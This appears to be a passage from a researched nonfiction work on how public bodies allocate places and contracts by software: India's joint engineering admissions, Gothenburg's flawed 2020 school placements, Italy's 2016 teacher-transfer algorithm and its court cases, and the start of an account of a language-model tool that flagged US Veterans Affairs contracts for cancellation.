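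In November 2015 Amsterdam's secondary schools chose a single lottery for the following year. If pupils differ only in their lottery number, a single lottery rules out swaps that would benefit both pupils, because whoever has the better number would already have taken the other's place. It also puts more pupils in their first choice than separate lotteries for each school, but fewer in one of their top two or three. No audit could have settled the dispute, since the software had applied the published rules correctly and the disagreement was about the rules.

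### India's two programs and three testing teams

The Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) used to admit students before the country's other centrally funded technical colleges. Candidates who later got a college they liked better left their IIT places empty. In 2014, 587 of the IITs' 9,784 places were vacant. An attempt at joint admissions in 2013 collapsed just before launch because it had neither written rules nor an algorithm, according to *Joint Seat Allocation System* (Informatics, 2015), an article from the government computing centre that built the later joint system.

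*Centralized Admissions for Engineering Colleges in India*, by Baswana, Chakrabarti and colleagues, describes the joint system they designed for 2015. IIT vacancies fell to 308 that year and 198 in 2017. Rerunning the 2017 lists under the old separate procedure produced 629 more vacancies, which is good evidence that the joint match caused the fall. Vacancies at the other colleges rose from 5,596 in 2014 to 6,510 in 2017, partly because new colleges had joined and partly because thousands of candidates accepted places and then gave them up. Officials rejected most of the designers' proposals to discourage this, calling one penalty too harsh.

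Indian law reserves 27 per cent of places in each programme for "other backward castes", 15 per cent for scheduled castes and 7.5 per cent for scheduled tribes. The software treats each programme as several smaller ones, one for each category, and candidates apply in a fixed order to those they qualify for. Colleges may not overbook, so the match runs again after candidates turn down places. In 2017 it took seven rounds. After each round the authority publishes the cutoffs for every programme and category.

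The designers had no real data to test on, because no candidate had ever submitted a joint list. The government centre wrote one version of the software in C#, and a team at IIT Kanpur wrote another in C++. Teams at three other IITs invented test data and wrote separate programs to check the results against each rule. They ran 50 test cases over two months. Once candidates began to submit lists, staff ran both versions on the latest data two or three times a day, compared the results and checked them with the same programs.

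The checks are much simpler than the matching. One confirms that each programme that refused a candidate had a cutoff better than the candidate's rank. Another confirms that the total number of places stays the same when the software moves unfilled reserved places to other candidates. The checking programs had everybody's lists, so they could run checks that no single candidate can.

The agreement between the two programs is limited evidence of correctness, because both teams worked from the same specification under the same two professors. A mistake in the specification would have appeared in both results, and a formal proof that the software follows its specification would not have caught it either. The designers found their two most interesting faults by testing the rules rather than the software.

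The first fault came from a rule giving the children of soldiers killed or disabled in service two places at each IIT, across all its programmes. With a quota of this kind, a stable match may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-complete. As a shortcut, the designers gave these candidates temporary extra places and then removed the extras one at a time. Each removal displaced an ordinary candidate, who applied elsewhere and might displace someone else. In rare cases this chain could come back to displace the candidate for whom the software had made room. The software would then undo the chain and create one extra place. This happened in one of the 50 test cases and never in a real match. From 2016 the colleges added places for these candidates, which removed the problem.

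The second fault was in a plan to raise the share of women at the IITs from 8 or 9 per cent to 14 per cent in 2018. Setting aside some places for women and the rest for men could cause women to lose places to lower-ranked men. Suppose a programme has 14 places for women and 86 for men, and 20 of its 100 best-ranked applicants are women. Six of those women would be refused, and six men ranked below 100th would get in. Simulations with the 2017 lists showed that this would happen to real candidates. The designers instead opened the remaining places to everyone and considered women for the women's places first. In 2018, 10 women took open places at the IITs, and places for men fell by 0.1 per cent from the year before.

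The data also kept changing. In 2016 exam re-marking changed candidates' scores, and new candidates joined even after the third round. Other candidates claimed a category but could not produce the certificate. The rules handle late changes by guaranteeing a place to any candidate whose rank beats the cutoff carried over from the previous round, even if the programme is full. This can overfill programmes but, like the FCC's freeze after a timeout, it breaks no promise. A rule that punished candidates for unproven claims lasted until 2018, when simulations showed that it had prevented fewer than 10 extra places.

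The authority runs two mock matches before the real one to find mistakes in candidates' lists. In 2017, 2,063 candidates who got nothing in the first mock match changed their lists and got a place in the first real round. The mock matches also give candidates an idea of the cutoffs. The typical error in the IIT cutoffs from the second mock match was 2.5 per cent.

Officials sometimes chose simpler software over a better match. Unfilled places reserved for other backward castes must go to other candidates, and Baswana and colleagues first proposed ranking those candidates for the places below the candidates with a reservation. This would have given candidates the best stable result, but officials feared that it would produce wrong cutoffs or have hidden faults. The designers instead ran the existing software, moved the empty places to the open category and ran it again, about four times in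 all. The result is still stable, but in theory some candidates could do better. *How to De-Reserve Reserves*, by outside economists, criticises this procedure and proposes building the transfer of places into each college's rule for choosing among applicants, which would again mean changing software that officials trust.

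## Gothenburg's 2020 school placement

In spring 2020 Gothenburg, Sweden's second-largest city, sent out school placements for about 12,000 pupils after a few spot checks. India's admissions officials, by contrast, ran two separately written programs on the same data before they relied on either. Gothenburg's software had no learned component and did only a small calculation, but it measured the distance from home to school in a straight line. Because a large river divides the city, a school on the opposite bank could count as close even if the journey there was long.

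### What the software should have done

Sweden's Education Act gives children the school their parents choose, unless that would deny another child a place near home. Under Swedish case law, a city that ranks applicants by distance must use the walking or cycling distance. Gothenburg's rules already followed this. According to the city's statement *Nya beslut om skolplaceringar i grundskolan* (Göteborgs Stad, 2020), every pupil had a right to a school within about two kilometres of home up to year 3, four kilometres in years 4 to 6 and eight in years 7 to 9, all measured along walking or cycling routes. If too many pupils applied to a school, those who lived nearest generally had priority.

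In *Nu öppnar skolvalet inför hösten 2020* (2019), Göteborgs Stad announced better tools, more staff and updated rules for the coming round, and promised decisions in late March. The decisions appeared on its website on 30 April. Administrators had previously made the placements with spreadsheets, and the city did not tell parents that this had changed.

Charlotta Kronblad, a former lawyer who studies digital transformation at the University of Gothenburg, was one of those parents. She describes the results in a chapter of *Algorithmic Rule* (2025), a book from the European think tank FEPS. The software placed her son's classmates in eight different schools. Four children from the same block got four different schools. About a hundred children from the district of Majorna got places at Lindholmen, which looks close on a map but is across the river, so they could not walk there and would have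 had to combine a tram, a bus and a boat.

Kronblad later sued the city, so she is a party to the dispute as well as its main chronicler. The city's auditors confirmed her central points a year later. They found that the software used straight-line distances, took too little account of parents' choices and had the wrong addresses for some schools. Kronblad goes further in an article for FEPS (2025), saying that the software considered only straight-line distance. That is hard to reconcile with the city's figure of 78 per cent of pupils getting their first choice. The city never gave her the code, so she could not check the claim.

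### How one wrong distance moves other children

This illustrative example uses invented numbers. Nora lives on the south bank and Elias on the north bank. Their preferred schools are full. Quay School, on the north bank, and Meadow School, on the south bank, each have one place left. The software tries to put each child in the nearest school with room, and if two children compete for a place, the nearer one gets it.

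| | Quay, straight line | Quay, on foot | Meadow, straight line | Meadow, on foot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 1.0 km | 9 km | 2.5 km | 3 km |
| Elias | 1.5 km | 1.8 km | 3.5 km | 12 km |

With walking distances, Elias goes to Quay and Nora to Meadow, and they walk 4.8 km in total. With straight-line distances, Nora takes the place at Quay because she seems to live closer, and Elias has to go to Meadow. They now walk 9 and 12 km, both over the city's limit.

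Suppose Elias's parents appeal, and an official corrects his distances. The file now lists him as 1.8 km from Quay but still lists Nora as 1.0 km away, so he loses again. The error that kept him out is in Nora's record, which his parents have no right to see.

The error can also displace a child who did not apply to Quay. Suppose there is a third school, Hill, on the north bank, with one place. Elias lives 2 km from it. Maja lives 2.4 km away, and it is her nearest school. When Nora takes the place at Quay, Elias takes the one at Hill, and Maja has to cross the river to Meadow. The software compared Elias and Maja correctly, but Maja lost her place because of the mistake about Nora at Quay.

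The straight-line distance was a specification error, which a second program written from the same instructions would have repeated.

### How many children it affected

According to the city's preliminary count in May 2020, 13 per cent of pupils got none of the schools they had asked for, up from 4 per cent the year before. The city warned that the years were hard to compare, because parents could list five schools in 2020 and only three in 2019. But a longer list makes it easier to get one of the listed schools, so the change cannot explain the rise. About 875 families appealed, and about 2,500 applied for a transfer.

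The city apologised in May and began sending out new offers. In early summer it admitted that it had broken its own eight-kilometre limit and offered to correct the placements of 450 children. It started with year 4, where officials reviewed placements whether or not the family had appealed. Families could accept the new place or keep the old one, and the city promised that no other pupil would lose a place they wanted to keep.

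That promise was fair to families who had already made plans, but it meant the city could offer only places that were still free. In the example, Elias could get into Quay only if Nora's family gave up her place or the school added one. Göteborgs Stad's *Grundskoleförvaltningen är klar med ansökningar om skolbyten* (2020) reports that about 2,100 pupils had applied for transfers by July, some for reasons unrelated to the new software. The city made offers to about 500 and refused 1,600, many because the schools they wanted were full.

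There is no agreed figure for how many children ended up in the wrong school. The 450 counts only those placed too far away. It would leave out Elias in the three-school example, because Hill is only 2 km from his home. The Stockholm School of Economics' *Tech seminar* (2022), which announced a talk by Kronblad, gives a figure of over 1,000 of the 12,000. Kronblad writes that about 700 children spent all three years of lower secondary school in the wrong school, and elsewhere that thousands were wrongly placed.

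An exact count would need a second run with walking distances and a decision on how much weight parents' choices should have had. Computing time was no obstacle, since Göteborgs Stad (2020) told the Swedish government in November 2020 that it had rerun the placement five times on a large scale that spring, and countless times on a smaller one, as circumstances changed. The city was arguing that a national agency would lack the local knowledge to run school choice, but that knowledge helps only if somebody checks the results.

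### Three reviews

The head of the city's schools department, Bengt Randén, ordered an internal audit in May by officials who had not worked on the placements. Göteborgs Stad's *Skolval 2020* (2020) reported the outcome in August, with an apology from Randén and a list of seven measures. He would reorganise the department and move the planning of school choice to a different division. The placement rules would follow the Education Act more closely, and politicians on the schools committee would get more information and influence. The department would plan places better, and fewer pupils would have to change schools and apply. There would also be an external review. None of the listed measures concerned testing the software or checking placements before they were sent out.

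The external reviewers reported in December that parents, managers and politicians had all put improper pressure on individual case officers (Göteborgs Stad, *Extern granskning av arbetet med skolval och skolplaceringar är klar*, 2020). In a sample of placements, they found none that a pupil had gained through such pressure. This is only modest reassurance, because the department had no case-management system and the reviewers saw a risk that officials had changed decisions without good grounds.

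The repairs had also created unequal treatment, because the department handled new placements and transfers side by side under different managers and its instructions changed during the work. Some schools had added places, which may have favoured particular pupils. Officials also disagreed about how far they could consider a child's special circumstances.

The city's auditors, who report to the council, not the schools department, published their findings on 17 March 2021. They gave the schools committee the harsher of their two grades of formal criticism but still recommended discharging its members from liability, according to Göteborgs Stad's *Stadsrevisionens granskning av verksamhetsåret 2020 avslutad* (2021). According to Kronblad's chapter, the department had ignored warnings about the straight-line distances from headteachers and the software's developers. Its rules also required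 officials to refer any decision that went against parents' wishes to a supervisor, but they did not do so. The chapter also reports that the person who formally made those decisions had never seen them.

The auditors also learned that the department had checked so little because it feared that administrators who saw the results would be tempted to change individual placements. This fear looks reasonable, since the external review found that people were pressuring administrators. But the department could have checked the list as a whole without letting anyone change it. Counting the pupils whose walking route was longer than eight kilometres would have revealed hundreds of cases before any family saw a decision.

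Gothenburg was not unusual in this. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) found that computers commonly made official decisions in Sweden and that automation usually made those decisions more efficient and more legally secure, but that control and follow-up were inadequate.

### The court case

Kronblad sued the city in May 2020, asking the Gothenburg Administrative Court to review the legality of the code and of the whole decision process, not to move her son. She argued that if the code was unlawful, every placement was invalid and the city would have to allocate all the places again.

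She first argued that software had made the decisions. State agencies in Sweden could already automate decisions, but a municipality could use software only to support a human decision until the law changed in July 2022. She also argued that the software had ignored parents' choices and used straight-line distances, and that the errors had spread from one child to the next.

Kronblad had asked the city for the code in about 20 emails and received neither the code nor a formal refusal. So she submitted an analysis of the actual placements and inferred from them how the software must have worked. The city replied that officials had made the decisions with the software as a support tool, and that it had done its best to respect parents' choices. By Kronblad's account, it offered no evidence for either claim.

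The court ruled that, because the parties disagreed about the facts, Kronblad had to disprove the city's version and "prove that the placement decisions were made by computer software". It found her analysis insufficient and did not ask to see the code.

The ruling is easier to defend than it first appears on the narrow question of who made the decisions. A list of placements cannot show whether an official approved each one, because an official with a spreadsheet could have produced the same list. But the city knew whether officials had approved the placements and could easily have proved it with a log of who opened which decision and when. Kronblad points out that the court had a duty to investigate and could have requested the material itself. Swedish courts also sometimes shift the burden of proof when only one side has access to the evidence. Italian courts had already ordered a ministry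 to hand over its source code in a dispute over teacher transfers.

Kronblad appealed, and the administrative court of appeal declined to hear the case. While her application to the Supreme Administrative Court was pending, the auditors published their report, which supported her on automation, distances and parents' choices. She submitted it as new evidence. The Supreme Administrative Court refused leave to appeal without giving reasons, which Swedish law allows, so no court ever examined the code.

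Parents could also appeal against a single placement to a national appeals board for schools. As the case of Elias shows, such an appeal looks at one decision, when the fault may lie several decisions earlier. It also helps only the families who know how to appeal. In its reply to the government, the city supported a proposal to have the selection criteria approved in advance instead of reviewing placements afterwards. That would help families understand the rules, but it would not have caught the 2020 fault, because Gothenburg's written distance rule was lawful and the code departed from it.

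### New rules, and Stockholm's worked example

Göteborgs Stad's *Nya regler för skolplacering i förskoleklass och grundskola* (2020) describes the new rules that the city's politicians adopted in October 2020. The rules cut the distance limit for years 7 to 9 from about eight kilometres to six. They gave younger pupils a right to one of their four nearest schools, and pupils in years 7 to 9 a right to one of their five nearest. Parents could see online which schools these were. When a school had too many applicants, priority now went to the child who would have the longest journey to another school, instead of the child who lived nearest.

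This method is called relative proximity, and Stockholm uses it too. The City of Stockholm's *Rules for decision on school placement*, adopted in April 2022, explains it with two children who want the last place at the same school. Lucas lives 700 metres from it and 850 from the next nearest school. Alice lives 500 metres from it and 600 from the next nearest. Being refused would add 850 − 700 = 150 metres to Lucas's walk but only 600 − 500 = 100 to Alice's, so Lucas gets the place although Alice lives closer. They then walk 1,300 metres in total, compared with 1,350 if Alice had got it.

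Stockholm's rules state that the city measures distances along its traffic office's network of pedestrian and cycle paths, not "as the crow flies". If two children have the same value, a computer draws lots. A parent with a map can therefore work out a child's value and spot a distance that runs across open water. Parents in Gothenburg could not do this in 2020 because they did not know what the software was measuring.

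Göteborgs Stad's *Beslut om skolplacering i förskoleklass och grundskola* (2021) reports that in the next round, 85 per cent of pupils whose parents had listed schools got their first choice, up from 79 per cent in the final figures for 2020, and the share who got none of their choices fell from 13 to 5 per cent. The corrected distances cannot explain all of the improvement. The city had also added places in crowded areas and reorganised its schools, about 1,800 fewer pupils needed a placement, and the share of families who listed any school fell from 90 to 80 per cent.

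Even under Stockholm's rule, Alice's parents can calculate her 100 metres, but they cannot check the refusal without knowing the school's cutoff, which the published rules do not guarantee they will be given.

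## Italy's 2016 teacher transfers

In the summer of 2016, Italy used software to reassign teachers across the whole country. The software had no learned component. It was meant to go through teachers' ranked lists and fill posts according to their scores. One court ordered the education ministry to hand over the program, and another ruled that the ministry had to prove the program followed the law. In Gothenburg, by contrast, no court ever examined the code.

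### Who had to move

The transfers followed a 2015 school reform that the government called "la Buona Scuola" (the good school). Huyskes reports in *The Machinery of Government* that the state hired about 100,000 teachers under the reform who had been on insecure contracts. For 2016/17 the state opened all vacant posts to a one-off round of transfers. Applying was optional for teachers hired by 2014/15, but the 2015 recruits had to take part to get a permanent posting.

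The ministry and the unions agreed the rules in a national contract in April 2016. Tribunale di Bari's *Intelligenza artificiale ed onere probatorio, in materia di procedura di mobilità straordinaria* (2023), a labour court ruling, quotes them at length. The contract used territorial areas, each containing several schools, and four phases:

| Phase | Who took part | Where they could go |
|---|---|---|
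| A | Teachers hired by 2014/15, and recruits from the first rounds of 2015 hiring | Schools in their own province |
| B | Teachers hired by 2014/15 who wanted to leave their province, and 2015 recruits who had passed a 2012 competition | Areas in other provinces for the first group, areas in one province for the second |
| C | 2015 recruits from old waiting lists | Every area in Italy |
| D | Other 2015 recruits who wanted to leave their province | Whatever posts remained |

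In phase C, each teacher had to rank every area in the country. If a list was incomplete, the ministry filled in the rest, starting from the province of the teacher's first choice. Teachers who sent no list took part with a score of zero. The software was supposed to first place teachers with legal precedence, such as parents of disabled children, and then everyone else by score. If scores were tied, the older teacher came first.

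Even a correct program would have sent many teachers far from home. Teachers in earlier phases had first pick, and in later years most vacancies were in the north, while most teachers who asked to move for family reasons had relatives in the south. In Lombardy's upper secondary schools, about 2,000 of the 4,500 teachers involved came from outside the region, according to VareseNews' *L'assessore Aprea preoccupata per l'avvio dell'anno scolastico* (2016). A distant post was therefore not proof of an error, but many teachers also found that colleagues with lower scores had got posts they themselves had wanted.

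*Italy* (Chiusi, 2020) reports 210,000 transfer requests and repeats the newspaper La Repubblica's estimate that the errors affected 10,000 teachers. It also describes how the software moved two teachers with autistic children from Calabria, in the far south, to Prato in Tuscany. The firmest figure comes from the education minister, Stefania Giannini, who told parliament in September 2016 that about 3,000 teachers, or 2.4 per cent of applicants, were going to court over violations of their priority. She did not explain what had caused the violations, but said that earlier years had brought 1,000 to 1,200 cases each and that there was probably "a more structural issue". *When Geography Shapes Preferences* (Cavallo and Doğan) cites her testimony. Her figure covers lawsuits a month after the final results. Some lawsuits may be unfounded, and many wronged teachers never sue. Her percentage implies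 about 125,000 applicants, so she and Chiusi were not counting the same thing.

### Getting the code

Gilda, a teachers' union, asked the ministry for the algorithm. On 15 September 2016 the ministry gave the union a memorandum in which the contractor, HPE Services, summarised the rules and described the program in ordinary Italian. The union's lawyer objected that the description left out some of the contract's conditions and asked for the source code. The ministry refused, arguing that code was not an administrative document and that copyright protected software as it protects books and films.

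TAR Lazio (2017), the administrative court for the region around Rome, rejected both arguments. The software alone determined where each teacher went, so the court treated it as an administrative act that the people affected could inspect. The judges reasoned that copyright protects a work from commercial exploitation by others but does not stop a union from copying it to defend its members. They also held that the memorandum could not replace the code, because it came from one side of the dispute and could not reveal programming errors. They added that teachers who could not read code could hire someone to read it for them.

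The ruling did not make the code public. Marongiu (2023), in *The Legal Qualification of Decision-Making Software in the Management of Employment Relationships*, points out that only people with a direct and current interest in the decision have this right of access.

### What the experts found

Gilda gave the code to four engineers, whom it described as experts from two universities in Rome. Molise Tabloid published the union's account of their report. The program for phase A was in COBOL, which dates from around 1960, and the program for phases B, C and D was in C. The engineers thought the code was far longer than such a simple task needed, and that several programmers had reworked it over the years to different standards.

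The listing also lacked some lines, and the ministry had not supplied files that the code referred to or a description of the database that phases B to D used for input and output. The engineers could not tell whether the ministry or its contractor had prepared the teachers' data and run the program. They concluded that these omissions ruled out a complete check of how the ministry had used the software.

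The report is weaker evidence of faulty software than its reputation suggests. Using two languages is not an error, and banks and governments still run working COBOL programs. Long, untidy code is more likely to contain mistakes, but the union's account identifies no instruction that sent a teacher to the wrong place. Huyskes attributes the report's harshest words, such as "confusing" and "redundant", to the court, but the report came from the union that was suing the ministry. The report's best-supported finding is that the ministry had not released enough for outsiders to check the transfers, even after a court order.

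The outcomes are better evidence of mistakes. Phase D was supposed to use only posts left over from phase C. If a phase C teacher was refused an area that a phase D teacher then got, the post had probably been available during phase C. The teacher in the Bari case complained of this.

### Score first or choice first?

The contract was unclear about how to combine scores and preferences. One clause said transfers would follow "an order of preference" among the areas. Some people took this to mean that a teacher who ranked an area first should have priority over everyone who ranked it lower, whatever their scores.

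Suppose Bari has one post left. Rosa has 50 points, ranks Lecce first and Bari second, and misses out on Lecce. Gino has 20 points and ranks Bari first. If scores come first, Rosa gets Bari. If choices come first, Gino gets it, and Rosa moves down a list that covers all of Italy, perhaps as far as Milan. Boston's old school assignment rule had the same flaw of putting choices first, but a pupil who lost out there did not have to move to another region.

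The Tribunale di Bari adopted the reasoning of a court in nearby Trani, which had rejected this reading. The Trani judge conceded that the wording was not particularly well chosen, but noted that under the next sentence the ministry would examine requests in order of score, highest first. Neither the Bari ruling nor the union's account of the code establishes which reading the programmers followed. If they put choices first, the software could have worked as they intended and still produced the results that teachers complained about.

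### Asking for a whole town

Cavallo and Doğan found a more lasting fault in the rules for Italy's ordinary yearly transfers, in which about 100,000 teachers take part. Teachers can list a single school or, if any school in an area will do, a whole municipality, district or province. Between 2019 and 2022, areas made up about a fifth to a quarter of first choices.

The ministry uses a version of deferred acceptance, the procedure that New York uses to assign school places. When a teacher lists an area, the software tries its schools one by one in an official order. If another teacher has asked for one of those schools by name, that teacher gets priority there, even with a lower score, as long as the area still has a free post at another school. The rule is in the contract, whose drafters assumed that the teacher who had asked for the area would get the next free school.

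Suppose a town has two schools, Dante and Galilei, and the next town has one, Volta. Each has one post.

| | Points | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70 | Any school in the first town | None |
| Bruno | 40 | Dante | None |
| Carla | 80 | Volta | Galilei |
| Dino | 90 | Volta | None |

Dante comes first in the official order, so the software considers Anna there alongside Bruno. Galilei is still free, so the software gives Dante to Bruno and Anna has to wait. Meanwhile Dino gets Volta, and Carla moves on to Galilei, where her 80 points beat Anna's 70. Anna stays at her old school, while Bruno, who has 30 points fewer, gets a post in the town she asked for. If she had listed only Dante, she would have got the post there. A teacher who wanted to return to her family in Catania had heard about this effect and asked on an online forum how to find out which schools had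 free posts, so that she could list them.

The rule does have a purpose, since it would have given both Anna and Bruno what they wanted if Carla had not applied to Galilei. In that case, ordinary deferred acceptance, trying the schools in the official order, would have put Anna at Dante and left Bruno with nothing and Galilei empty.

Cavallo and Doğan propose a procedure that checks whether leaving Anna out would reduce the number of teachers it can place. At first, the number would fall from three to two because nobody else wants Galilei, so Anna takes Galilei for the time being and Bruno has Dante. Once Carla applies to Galilei, leaving Anna out no longer changes the number. Anna can then compete for Dante on points, and she displaces Bruno. The procedure is strategy-proof, and no teacher loses a preferred post to someone with lower priority.

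The researchers ran both procedures on real lists from about 10,000 pre-school teachers. The existing rule violated the priority of 1,310 teachers (12.9 per cent), and the new one violated nobody's. The count is an estimate, because the researchers lacked some of the data that determine priority. However, judged by their own lists, 37.7 per cent of the teachers did better under the existing rule and only 0.4 per cent did better under the new one. A ministry that wanted to satisfy as many teachers as possible might keep the existing rule, but Italian courts treat respect for priority as a matter of equal treatment under the constitution.

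The data begin three years after the mass transfer, so they cannot show how many of the 2016 cases came from this rule. Phase C also worked differently, since teachers ranked areas and provinces instead of schools. But a permanent fault in the rule would help explain the roughly one thousand lawsuits a year that Giannini said were filed before 2016. New software that followed the same contract would reproduce the fault.

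### The Council of State's rulings

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, issued several rulings in 2019 on the ministry's use of algorithms to assign teachers. The Consiglio di Stato's *Sent. 08-04-2019, n. 2270* (2019) decided a case that teachers had brought against the ministry and its office in Puglia. It concerned the posts an algorithm gave to teachers hired under the 2015 plan, not the 2016 transfers. The judges accepted that automation has clear benefits for large, standardised procedures but found the program impossible to understand. According to Marongiu, they held that an algorithm's rule is still a general administrative rule, even in mathematical form, and that judges can review it fully.

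The Lazio court was more critical of automation than the Council. In TAR Lazio's *Sentenza del 27.5.2019, n. 6606* (2019), teachers challenged transfers to areas they had not requested or had ranked near the bottom of their lists. The journal that published the ruling marked it as partly contrary to the Council's. Nicotra and Varone (2019) quote the question behind these cases, which is whether a procedure's size can justify handing it to an impersonal mechanism that cannot weigh individual circumstances. Chiusi reports that in September 2019 the Lazio court called full automation a "deleterious Orwellian perspective" and said that software could only assist officials.

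The Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472*, the first of three consecutively numbered rulings on the 2016 transfers, rejected that view and called for an unemotional approach to the subject. The court wanted officials to use software to assign posts by objective criteria, because doing so saves time and excludes negligence or bias by individual officials. It saw no reason in principle to bar software from decisions that involve discretion. It then drew three principles from European law, mainly the EU's data protection regulation.

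The first principle gives people the right to know that an automated process is deciding about them and to receive meaningful information about its logic. The authority must be able to explain who wrote the algorithm, how they developed it, which priorities it applies and which data it uses, in terms that connect the formula to the legal rule. A supplier cannot plead confidentiality, because it accepts the need for transparency by selling software for public decisions. The second principle forbids an algorithm from being the only decision-maker, so a person must be able to check, confirm or reject the result. The third requires the authority to correct inaccurate data and prevent discrimination on grounds such as ethnic origin, religion, health or trade union membership.

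The ministry lost on the first principle because it had assumed that whatever the algorithm did was lawful. The court held that an authority must always prove this and explain it in technical terms. In the April case, teachers had proved individual breaches of the law. In December the court ruled that the transfers were unlawful simply because nobody could understand how the software had assigned the posts. The Swedish court, by contrast, had required the parent to prove how Gothenburg made its decisions.

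The second principle is harder to apply to a procedure of this size. No official can reconsider 210,000 requests by hand, and signing a list without reading it does not check the results. Officials could more usefully look for teachers who lost a post to someone with lower priority. In the yearly transfers, the ministry publishes a list of the teachers assigned to each school, with their scores and other priority rights, so teachers can already check this for the schools they requested.

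The December ruling also faulted a written rule unrelated to the software. Teachers of pupils with disabilities had to stay in that kind of post for five years. The ministry had not waived this requirement for the special round, although it had waived a three-year restriction for other teachers, and the court found this unequal.

### One teacher at a time

The Council's rulings did not automatically give anyone a new post. The teacher in the Bari case had listed twelve areas in Calabria, but the software sent him to Puglia. He sued in July 2021 and won in May 2023, almost seven years after the transfer. The judge ordered the ministry to assign him to his first choice or another area he had listed.

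The judge took his reasoning from the court in Trani, which had quoted the Council of State and concluded that an unexplained algorithm made the whole procedure unlawful. That conclusion does not show that a particular teacher would have won a particular post under a lawful procedure. The Trani court therefore also relied on evidence that Puglia had had posts for a teacher whom the software had sent to Friuli, in the far north-east, and required the ministry to show that there had been none. It ordered the ministry to move her to Puglia even if that meant exceeding the normal number of staff. This remedy costs money but displaces nobody, whereas Gothenburg could offer families only the places that were still free.

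Teachers also had to choose the right court. The Lazio court had said in 2017 that transfers of public employees were a matter for labour judges, although administrative judges could order the ministry to release documents about them. Marongiu analyses a May 2023 ruling in which the same court declined to hear a substitute teacher's complaint about a newer algorithm, because the ministry had acted as an employer and not as a public authority. Under the test he describes, administrative courts hear attempts to annul a general rule, and labour courts hear individual teachers' claims to a place in the ranking. Both kinds of court can therefore judge the same program, but the labour courts, which can most easily help a teacher, decide only that teacher's case.

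Marongiu also doubts that software using machine learning could meet these standards, because no official could reconstruct the reasons for its decisions. This objection is strong against software that learns which teacher deserves a post, but much weaker against a learned component that only speeds up the search for a result under published rules, as in the FCC's feasibility checker, because the rules still explain the result.

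### The system for temporary posts

The ministry stopped using the 2016 algorithm, but in summer 2020 it introduced another to assign temporary posts. One in five teachers in Italy had a short-term contract in 2020/21. Schools had previously called candidates to meetings to choose posts in person. According to AlgorithmWatch's *The algorithm that blew up Italy's school system*, the new software compares candidates' preferences with vacancies, provisionally assigns a candidate, and replaces them if it finds a match with a higher score.

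The main complaint is that the software passes over candidates for later vacancies after they miss out on an earlier one. Suppose Sara has 100 points and lists two schools. The first has one vacancy, which goes to someone with 110 points. A post then opens at the second school, and the software gives it to Tommaso, who has 60 points, because it now counts Sara as having dropped out. It is unclear whether this was a coding mistake or a rule the ministry had chosen. Union officials also told AlgorithmWatch that a confusing online form led teachers to enter wrong data, and that the parameters differed between regions. Gilda again asked for the software, received only part of what it needed for an analysis, and went back to the Lazio court.

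Timing caused a different problem in 2023. ANSA's *Cub Scuola, assurdo l'algoritmo per entrate in ruolo e supplenze* (2023) reports a union's complaint that the ministry was hiring about 50,000 permanent teachers at almost the same time as it filled more than 170,000 temporary posts. The union said new permanent teachers could not take their names off the temporary list in time, so they would block posts that the ministry would have to reassign in a second round. Indian colleges had left places empty for a similar reason before they combined their admissions.

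The 2016 affair seems to have done little to make the rest of the Italian government more open. Huyskes interviewed 14 officials, lawyers and technologists between 2022 and 2024, out of 35 people she approached. One, from a state-controlled technology company, said the affair had "created fear in administrations". Others described offices that bought software without realising it contained an algorithm. One large agency told researchers it did not use algorithms, "only computer systems". The sample is small, and Huyskes worked for Privacy Network, a group that campaigns on these issues, but the number of refusals supports her point about secrecy.

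The education ministry was an exception. In 2022 it answered two requests from Privacy Network with full documentation of its newer algorithm, including the code, which Huyskes calls unprecedented in Italy. An outsider with the code can find a rule like the one that treated Sara as a drop-out. To learn why a colleague with a lower score got a particular post, a teacher also needs the data that the software used.

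## Language models in public purchasing

The Italian judges who ruled on the teacher transfers could compare the outcome with a written contract, however badly drafted. Some public buyers now use software whose task nobody has written down as rules precise enough for that kind of comparison. They give a document to a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce plausible writing, along with a prompt that explains in ordinary prose what they want. The model returns a label or a score, usually with a reason. In 2025 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) used such a tool to mark contracts for possible cancellation, and Albania's prime minister named another AI system as minister for public procurement.

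### A tool written in a day

In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The VA, which runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, had about 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government, had the job of sorting them for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, then run by Elon Musk. ProPublica (2025), an investigative news organisation, obtained his code and the list it produced, showed both to half a dozen experts and interviewed him. Lavingia started on 17 March and finished a first version of the code the next day, with AI's help.

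He said that nobody could do the review by hand in 30 days, and he was right. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about seven years of full-time work to read only the first 2,500 words of every contract. Without software, officials would have had to review a small sample or cancel contracts by category without opening them. A tool that processes every contract and flags what people should check first could be better than either.

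### What the model read and what it was asked

Lavingia's program ran each contract through the model twice, first to extract ten facts, including the supplier's name and the total value, and then to decide whether the contract was "munchable", his word for one that the VA could cancel. Both times the model received only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words by ProPublica's estimate. The opening pages of a government contract contain little more than summary information. OpenAI already sold models that could take more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the VA had under contract.

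*DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a ProPublica analysis reprinted by the Orlando Advocate, gives the wording of the prompt. Lavingia sorted services by their distance from the patient. Bedside nursing (level 0) and consultants whose work VA staff could not take over (level 1) were safe. Everything "multiple layers removed from veterans care" was munchable, and so was any service that VA employees could easily provide instead. He did not define a layer or explain which skills the employees had.

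He then added long lists of examples, some of which pull in opposite directions:

| Keep | Cancel |
|---|---|
| Maintenance of critical medical equipment | Healthcare technology management |
| IT infrastructure that directly supports patient care | Basic IT support |
| Audits of medical billing and coding | Administrative oversight roles |
| Supply of medicines | "Lifecycle management" of medicines |

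A contract to service hospital scanners could go in either column of the first row. A solver given contradictory constraints would report that no answer exists, as the FCC's feasibility checker did when stations could not fit. A language model produces an answer anyway, and the reader can't tell from it that the instructions conflicted.

Lavingia or his colleagues also revised the prompt after looking at earlier results. All the corrections ProPublica found were for contracts the model had failed to mark. Lavingia thought one of them probably came from a session where someone at DOGE complained that the tool was not aggressive enough. Correcting only for missed contracts makes wrongly marked ones more common, so the final list probably reflected DOGE's desire for cuts more than the contracts themselves.

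### Three kinds of wrong answer

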